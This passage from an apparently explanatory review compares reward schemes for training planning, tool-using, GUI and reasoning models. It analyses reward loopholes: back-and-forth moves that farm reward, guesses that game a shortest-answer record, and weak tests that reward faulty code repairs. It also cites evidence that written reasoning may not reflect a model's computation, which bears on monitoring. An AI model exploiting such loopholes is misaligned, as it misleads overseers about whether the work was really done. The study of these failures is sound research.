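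Writing any text of a familiar form may help by giving the network more computation before it outputs a path. The swapped text may also be easier to write. Across all the test mazes, about a third of the answers from models trained on correct steps contained malformed search text, compared with 10% or less for the swapped models. Part of the swapped models' advantage could therefore come from making fewer formatting errors in a long, exacting record. Models trained on a mix of the two kinds of example did worse than models trained on either kind alone, which Valmeekam and colleagues take as a sign that consistency matters more than meaning.

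Reinforcement learning rewarded the model only for its plan, whether or not the search steps were valid. In mazes with random walls, it raised the share of correct plans by 33 percentage points, but the share of those plans with valid search steps fell by almost half. In mazes without loops, that second share rose slightly, so this training doesn't always weaken the link between the search and the plan, though it doesn't specifically reward that link either.

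These models were trained only on mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that had already been trained on a large body of text. They used 50,000 mazes without loops, with the search steps written as English sentences. The table shows the model's share of correct plans on four kinds of maze. Only the first kind was used in this training.

| Training | No loops | Long corridors | Caves | Random walls |
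|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct search steps | 100% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped search steps | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

These results look quite different from the earlier ones, though Valmeekam and colleagues call them largely consistent. Training on correct steps worked better than training on swapped steps for every kind of maze, and swapped steps were no real improvement on answers alone. In the first two kinds of maze, every correct plan from the model trained on correct steps followed a valid search. The meaning of the steps evidently made more difference for this model. It may have been trained on mazes before, in which case it mainly needed to learn the answer format, as the paper suggests. Learning the search seemed to hurt performance only in the caves, where training on answers alone worked best.

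### Rewarding each move that shortens the path

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Planning*, trained a model that plans in pictures. The model has 7 billion parameters and had learned only from images and video. It receives a picture of a small grid and draws the next state, then the one after that, until the agent in the picture reaches the goal. A program compares successive pictures to work out each move, and a distance map from breadth-first search determines the reward:

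1 for a move that brings the agent closer to the goal
0 for any other legal move
−5 for an illegal move, such as going through a wall

If this reward were summed over an episode, it would have the same loophole as the bicycle experiment. Moving away earns 0 and moving back earns 1, so the model could collect reward by going back and forth. Xu and colleagues avoid this by judging each move on its own. The model takes part of a path, generates ten candidates for the next picture, and learns from the differences between their immediate rewards. Looking one step ahead is enough here because the distances are exact and the whole grid is visible.

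The baseline was the same model trained to imitate one optimal path per grid. In FrozenLake, the agent has to avoid holes in the ice; in Maze, find its way between walls; and in MiniBehavior, pick up a printer and put it on a table. An answer counts as an exact match if it is any of the shortest solutions.

| Training | FrozenLake | Maze | MiniBehavior | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating optimal paths | 75.4% | 59.0% | 33.8% | 56.1% |
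| Rewarding moves | 91.6% | 74.5% | 75.8% | 80.6% |

The rewarded model also made illegal moves in a smaller share of its failed attempts, 25% to 37% compared with 61% to 78% for the imitator.

Neither model had learned a general method for finding paths. In FrozenLake, the rewarded model solved 82.4% of 6×6 grids, the largest size used in training, but only 20.4% of 7×7 grids. The imitator solved 9.6% of the 7×7 grids. In Maze, both models solved about 10% of the 7×7 grids, whereas breadth-first search would solve all of them.

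### Why the rewarded model began with random walks

Xu and colleagues started the reward training from a model trained on random walks, even though it solved only 11.1% of the FrozenLake problems and the imitator already solved many grids. Before the rewards, this model's task was to draw legal moves of every kind.

GRPO learns by comparing candidates, so if all ten show the same move, they earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from, whether the move was good or bad. Xu and colleagues measured the *entropy* of the imitator's moves, which is high when a model varies its choices and zero when it always makes the same one. This entropy fell almost to zero during training. Earlier versions of the imitator varied their moves more, but many of those moves were illegal. The model trained on random walks varied its moves almost as much as a random planner while making fewer illegal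 ones.

The random walks also gave the rewarded model about 170,000 extra training examples in FrozenLake. To check whether the extra examples explained its advantage, Xu and colleagues trained another model on the random walks and then on the optimal paths. It averaged about 61%, worse than the ordinary imitator's 75.4%, so the extra data alone didn't help.

Starting from an imitator can work. Zhang and colleagues' navigation model, for example, improved considerably under reinforcement learning after an imitation stage. Such improvement depends on whether the imitator still varies its choices enough for some attempts to turn out better than others. Copying one path per problem tends to remove that variety, and further reinforcement learning can remove more of it.

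### The same reward in a text model

The reward worked much less well for a model that received the same pictures but wrote its moves as words. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on FrozenLake. The model's exact-match rate was 68.6% after supervised training on optimal paths and 54.4% after training with the reward for each move.

They suspect that part of the problem lay in how they scored a written answer. This model wrote all its moves before receiving any reward, and the reward was the average over the moves. An answer with three good moves followed by three useless ones therefore scored the same as one with the useless moves first. So they tried rewarding the share of the path that the model completed before its first mistake, which gives the first answer 0.5 and the second 0. Accuracy rose to 60.1%, still below that of supervised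 training.

They attribute the rest of the gap to errors in reading the picture. When they had supervised versions of the model describe the grid before solving it, 22% to 26% of the descriptions were wrong. Rewarding the moves does little to help the model discover that it misread a wall. The supervised model also trained for 30 passes over the data and the rewarded one for 10, so the comparison may understate what the reward can do.

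The distance map here was exact, whereas the provers used by Setlur and colleagues estimated the chance of a correct final answer. An exact reward was evidently not enough when the model had to write the whole plan from a picture it often misread.

### Later tests on the same tasks

Two papers from 2026 use the same three tasks to test related questions, not to repeat the original experiment. In *Resolving State-Representation Mismatch*, Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained better results without any reward. They also started from Qwen2.5-VL, but added a small memory that the model updates after each move, so it doesn't have to describe or redraw the grid.

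Their supervised training uses more of the oracle's information than a single path. It spreads 70% of the target probability evenly over the optimal moves and 30% evenly over all the safe moves. In the middle of an open grid, with four safe moves of which two are optimal, each optimal move gets 0.7/2 + 0.3/4 = 0.425 and each of the others gets 0.075. This therefore doesn't penalise the model for breaking ties differently from the planner, and the model keeps some variety in its moves.

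Xiao and colleagues' model averaged 93.2% exact matches, compared with 80.6% for the rewarded picture model, a figure they appear to take from the original paper. Most of the gain probably comes from the memory. When they put all of the probability on optimal moves, the model solved 91.8% of the Maze problems, and its choices had almost no entropy, which suggests that these mazes rarely had ties between optimal moves. This setup was close to ordinary imitation, and it still beat the rewarded picture model's 74.5%. Including the safe moves raised the score to 96.3%.

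The comparison between imitation and reward in *Visual Planning* therefore holds for one kind of model and one kind of imitation. A designer with a full distance map can turn it into either a reward or a supervised target, but that choice may matter less than how the model keeps track of its position.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether skill on one task carried over to another. The rewarded picture model, trained only on FrozenLake, solved 6.8% of the Maze problems, while their own model solved 33.6%. Both tasks require finding a shortest path around obstacles, so a model that had learned to plan in general should have done better than 6.8%, unless it couldn't recognise the new walls.

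Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated reading the map from planning in *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation*. They started with the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a newer vision-language model, which solved 11.2% of problems. Supervised training on reference plans raised this to 18.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 16.2%. Again, reinforcement learning did slightly worse than supervised training in a model that writes text, although the reward here depended only on the finished answer, not on each move.

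Another method reached 30.5%. The model first trained on reading the grid, then wrote its own answers. At each word, a teacher that had the exact map and the reference plan supplied probabilities for the next word. This resembles action matching with a replanning oracle. The teacher did not help without the map, and the result fell to 21.3% when the teacher lacked the reference plan.

The original model misread grids, but it also planned poorly from correct maps. On a separate set of test problems, it solved only 35.2% when Luo and colleagues gave it the exact map as text. Training it to read the grid made it better at recognising the layout but lowered this success rate to 24.3%.

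### What small mazes can say about large models

Large models can solve some of these problems without any training on them. Luo and colleagues tested several with instructions alone. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, released in 2025, solved 96.0% of the FrozenLake problems on grids up to 8×8, 44.1% of the Maze problems and 61.0% in MiniBehavior. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 69.2%, 21.3% and 35.7%, so a low score for a small or older model is a poor guide to what current models can do. Gemini 3 Flash's Maze score still fell steeply with grid size, from 75.6% on 3×3 problems to 16.4% on 6×6 ones.

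The theory of Wang and colleagues should also be applied to large models with care. It assumes that the model learns a single fixed graph from examples and bases its prediction only on the target and the current node. A large model can read a new map in its instructions and write out intermediate steps, neither of which fits these assumptions. The argument about diversity applies more easily to large models, since it depends mainly on all correct answers earning the same reward and the model learning from the ones it produces.

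The experiments on search steps show that a model can reach a correct answer without relying on the readable steps it writes. They don't show how often this happens in large models. Valmeekam and colleagues argue against relying on such text to monitor a model where safety is critical until there is better evidence that it reflects the model's internal computation. The results from their small models support that caution, but their 8-billion-parameter model wrote valid searches before every correct plan in familiar mazes. They recommend verifying the solution with a separate program, which in a maze only has to replay the moves and check whether they reach the exit.

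## What is used when no optimum can be computed?

A search program can compute the shortest path through a maze, but most office, coding and web tasks have no such solver. To find the fewest clicks needed to book a flight, a designer would need a graph of every screen the website can show. No practical program can find the shortest correct explanation of a mathematical result, either.

When no optimum can be computed, designers replace the oracle's solution with one they already have, either a recorded solution from a person or a stronger model, or the best solution the agent itself has found so far. The formulas often look like those for mazes, but the scores mean something different. In a maze, a length ratio of 1 means that no shorter route exists. A perfect match with a recording means only that the agent did what the expert did, and equalling the best length so far means only that the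 agent has not yet found a shorter solution.

### A plan with two calls swapped

Language models can answer some questions by calling tools, such as a database or a calculator. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a complete plan before any tool runs. Each step names a tool and describes what to find out with it. If the reference plan has m steps, step i of the model's plan earns

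1/m if i ≤ m and its tool is the same as the reference plan's tool at step i, otherwise 0

The reward for the plan is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Suppose the question is how many people live in each square kilometre of Norway, and each lookup has its own tool.

| Plan | Tools in order | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | population, area, divide | 1 |
| Lookups swapped | area, population, divide | 1/3 |
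| Useless call first | currency, population, area, divide | 0 |
| Useless call last | population, area, divide, currency | 1 |
| Population of Sweden by mistake | population, area, divide | 1 |

Swapping the two lookups gives the same answer, since neither depends on the other, but it cuts the plan's reward by two thirds. As with tied shortest paths, the reward depends on which valid solution the designer happened to record. The paper says the formula discourages overly long plans, but a useless call at the end doesn't lower the reward. Neither does the mistake about Sweden, because the formula compares only the tools. A designer could fix the ordering problem by recording which calls need the results of others and accepting any order that respects those dependencies.

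On ToolHop, a set of questions that require several tool calls, the trained system answered 56.5% correctly, compared with 46.2% for the same base model after supervised training. That gap is weak evidence of the reward's effect, because the full system also practised using each tool beforehand, and without this practice it answered only 33.9% correctly. Replacing the plan reward with a reward for final success was a more direct test, and it lowered the result to 23.4%. The step-by-step reference therefore helped a lot here, even though it can penalise valid plans. Many ToolHop questions may leave little freedom in the order of calls, since one call often needs the result of another.

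### Matching an expert's taps

Programs that operate a phone or computer through its screen raise the same problem at the level of single actions. *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, trained on about 15,000 recordings of people or programs using Android apps, without operating a live phone. The model proposes eight actions at each recorded screen. The training program links the first proposals from all the screens into one attempt, the second proposals into another, and so on. It scores each action against the recorded expert's action on the same screen. A tap scores higher the closer it is to the expert's tap, and typed text scores higher the more it overlaps with the expert's text.

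The program cuts each attempt at the first action that doesn't match well enough. The attempt as a whole then receives

average action score + T/N + 1 if the task was completed

where T is the length of the attempt and N is the length of the expert's recording. If six actions match a ten-step recording perfectly and the seventh doesn't, the reward is 1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.6, leaving the failed step out of the count. A full match earns 3.

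The expert's length has a different role here from the shortest length in a maze. A longer route through a maze lowers the length ratio L\*/L, whereas a longer attempt here earns more, because an attempt continues only while it matches the recording. T/N therefore measures how far the model followed the recording, and the model can't earn anything by finding a shorter way. If it opens a settings page through a shortcut that the expert didn't use, the attempt ends, because the recording contains no picture of the screen that the shortcut would have opened.

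In return, the model gets precise feedback, because the program spreads the reward over the steps before the first mismatch and penalises the mismatch. In tasks of at least 14 steps, the share of correct actions reached about 66%, whereas it levelled off at 58% to 60% when the model was trained with one sparse reward per attempt. An action again counted as correct if it matched a recording. In live Android apps, the model completed 33.7% of tasks. Zhou and colleagues compared that figure with other teams' models, not with their own sparse-reward version, so the benefit of step rewards in live apps is unknown.

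In another reported task, the agent had to resend a text message and succeeded only after recovering from two mistakes in a row. Ending each attempt at the first mismatch gives a model little practice at recovering from mistakes.

### One valid action or several

*LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost by rewarding a model for matching a single reference action. Its model operates a desktop computer, where a user can open a file by double-clicking it or by selecting it and pressing Enter. People checked several valid actions for each of about 11,000 screens. The reward was then the model's best match with any action in the set, instead of with one recorded action.

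The starting model had 2 billion parameters and had already learned from a larger teacher model. The table gives its success rates on live tasks, averaged over five runs. OSWorld is a widely used test, and Lite-Bench is the paper's own.

| Further training | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 55.9% |
| Reward for matching one action | 6.6% | 52.9% |
| Reward for matching any valid action | 11.8% | 60.6% |

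Rewarding the model only for matching one recorded action cut its success on OSWorld by almost half. Accepting alternative actions brought success on that test back to barely above its starting level. Because the experiment changes only which actions are accepted, it is the clearest evidence in this area that relying on a single recording can do harm. Finding the alternatives takes a lot of human work, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets don't include every correct action.

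Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, call this problem *partial verifiability*. A match shows that an action is right, but a mismatch doesn't show that it is wrong. They keep the single reference but penalise the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, and they weaken the updates from low-scoring actions when those updates are least reliable. Their 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on live Android tasks was 15.6 percentage points higher than that of the model they started from, though this gain also includes the effect of new supervised training.

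### Similarity to an expert's written steps

Deciding whether two pieces of text match is harder than comparing two taps. *SWE-RL* (2025) trains a model to repair software and compares its *patch*, the set of changes to the code, with a human programmer's. When the reward was 1 for an identical patch and 0 otherwise, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training. Rewarding partial similarity worked better.

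Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, apply partial similarity to each step of a solution. They took 1,000 hard problems, mostly mathematical, with solutions written by a stronger model, and split each solution into steps. The learner sees the problem and the expert's steps so far, reasons in its own words, and then writes the next step. Only that step receives a score, which is

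2M/T

where M is the amount of text in matching blocks and T is the combined length of the two steps. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

Suppose the expert writes "x = 12/4" and the learner writes "x = 3". The texts share four characters ("x = ") out of 13 in total, so the score is 2 × 4/13, or 0.62. If the learner writes the incorrect "x = 12/5", seven characters match out of 16 in total, and the score is 2 × 7/16, or 0.88. The reward can therefore favour a wrong step that looks like the expert's over a correct one that doesn't. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a related weakness in software repair, where textual similarity below 0.5 was unreliable. Comparing the meaning of the patches with a language model worked better.

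Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged its scores on four sets of competition and university problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitating the full solutions | 16.6 |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| Reward for similarity of the whole solution | 25.9 |
| Reward for similarity of each step | 27.6 |
| Similarity of each step, then final answer | 28.3 |

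Rewarding only the final answer did not raise the score, while rewarding similar steps raised it by three points. This gain depended on discarding problems where all the learner's attempts scored nearly the same. Without this filter, the score with the step reward was only 24.7. Some test sets are small, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

Training the model to imitate the same expert solutions made it much worse. One likely reason is that imitation trains the model to reproduce every word, whereas the step reward lets it reason in its own way before it commits to a step.

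For software repair, Deng and colleagues scored each of the model's commands against the expert's. When given the files that needed changing, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems in a standard test. Another team's model, which started from the same base model and learned by imitation, fixed 8.4%. The two models learned from different demonstrations, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also did not include a model trained on whether its repairs worked.

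### The shortest correct answer so far

A best-so-far reference requires no expert. Lehnert and colleagues used one for Searchformer when they replaced its training records with shorter ones the model had written itself. *ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a reward to make language models reason more briefly about mathematics.

The training program stores the length of the shortest correct answer that the model has given to each problem, measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model writes. If ℓ\* is this record and ℓ is the length of a new answer, the reward is

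1 if the answer is correct and ℓ ≤ 1.1 × ℓ\*
0.5 if it is correct but longer
0 if it is wrong

If the record for a problem is 5,000 tokens, correct answers of up to 5,500 tokens earn a reward of 1. If the model later solves the problem in 2,000 tokens, the limit drops to 2,200, and a correct answer of 4,000 tokens earns 0.5 instead of 1. The limit drops whenever the model beats its own record, and it never goes back up.

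This reference resembles the length ratio, except that the program has to estimate the shortest length from the model's own attempts. Unlike a recorded solution, it doesn't favour any particular method.

Bian and colleagues trained three models and tested them on five sets of mathematical problems. The changes are relative to each original model and averaged over the five sets.

| Model | Answer length | Accuracy |
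|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | −65.5% | +4.5% |
| 7 billion parameters | −62.1% | +1.8% |
| 8 billion parameters | −77.2% | +5.3% |

On AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, the largest model's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 65.6%, and its average answer shrank from about 11,900 tokens to 4,600.

The shorter answers are clearly an effect of the training, but the accuracy gains are harder to explain. Any further training on 40,000 problems might have improved the models, and Bian and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a matched comparison with the underlying training method. The tests also cut answers off at 16,384 tokens. Many of the original model's answers to hard problems reached that limit and failed, so shorter answers alone would raise the score.

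### How a lucky guess could set the standard

The program checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess can set the record for the shortest correct answer. Suppose a model can guess in 100 tokens and be right 10% of the time, or derive the answer in 3,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time. Once a guess is correct, only correct answers of up to 110 tokens earn the full reward for the rest of training, and a correct derivation earns 0.5. Deriving the answer is still the better choice, because it earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average and guessing earns 0.1.

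The partial reward for long answers prevents the model from learning to guess. Without it, a correct but long derivation would earn 0, while a guess would still earn 0.1. An experiment with the smallest model shows how much this matters.

| Reward for a correct but long answer | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 average length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 314 |
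| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| Original model | 27.9% | 81.0% | 4,636 |

With no partial reward, the model wrote very short and mostly wrong answers. A reward of 0.7 gave higher accuracy than the chosen setting of 0.5 on four of the five test sets, so the chosen setting gives up some accuracy for brevity.

Even when a correct derivation earns a reward of 0.5, guessing can earn more on some problems. A derivation that succeeds only 30% of the time earns 0.15 on average, which is less than a guess that is right 20% of the time earns. The risk is greatest for hard problems with few plausible answers. A designer could reduce it by lowering the record only after several correct answers of about the same length.

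### Rewarding any solution that works

An *outcome-only reward* depends on whether the result is right, regardless of the steps the agent took. In software repair, the designer can check the result by applying the patch and running the tests. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) gives a patch one reward if every test passes, another in proportion to the failing tests it fixed, and a third in proportion to the passing tests it didn't break. Two patches that pass the same tests earn the same reward even if they share no lines of code.

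*RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in chemistry, training an agent to plan how to make a molecule from ingredients that a laboratory can buy. A complete route earns 1 and an incomplete one −1, with small deductions for faulty tool calls. The agent also loses 0.02 for each reaction step beyond 20, up to a limit of 0.3, and faces the same penalty for excessive searching. The known routes for the training molecules average about six steps, so a route twice that long usually loses nothing for its length. Unusual routes can therefore score well, but the agent has little reason to find a short one.

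The main weakness of outcome-only rewards is that they penalize every step of a failed attempt without identifying which ones were mistakes. *StainFlow* (2026) points out that successful attempts may contain redundant actions, so success doesn't show that every step was useful.

The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes a compromise for phone agents, which uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads the whole attempt and rates each action +1 if it was necessary, 0 if it was harmless but useless, and −1 if it led the task off course. It also estimates how many sub-goals the task needs, and the attempt as a whole earns

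½ · (sub-goals reached / sub-goals needed) + ½ · (sub-goals needed / steps taken)

The formula for phone agents resembles the maze reward of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, with a judge's opinion in place of the shortest path length. But it has no upper limit, and it lacks the maze reward's condition that the agent receives the second half only if it reaches the goal. If a task needs five sub-goals and the agent stops after one useful step, it earns 0.1 + 2.5 = 2.6, more than the 1 it would earn for completing the task in five steps. A designer who uses this formula should cap the second half and give it only for completed tasks.

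### When the outcome is costly or impossible to check

The best argument for reference-based rewards is that they can provide a training signal even when every attempt at a problem fails. In that case, an outcome-only reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, but similarity to an expert's step can still separate a nearly right attempt from one that is far off. Deng and colleagues designed their method for this situation. It works only if the expert's solution divides cleanly into steps and the learner is already good enough to produce sensible attempts.

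Checking the outcome can also be slow or risky. Deng and colleagues mention the time it takes to test a software patch. Wu and colleagues point out that live training of agents that operate a computer needs an environment that the designer can reset after every attempt and where mistakes do no damage. In contrast, a designer can score a recording without running anything.

Some tasks have no outcome check. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code as the main source of reward when tests are available. For repairing security flaws, where often no test can show that the flaw is gone, it recommends rewarding similarity to a known repair.

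Even where tests exist, they can be too weak. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems. The study generated new tests on which these patches behaved differently from the human-written ones, and concluded that the original tests were weak. An agent trained on such tests could earn the full reward for a faulty repair. The study used the human patch as a reference for how the program should behave, so a correct repair with completely different code would still pass.
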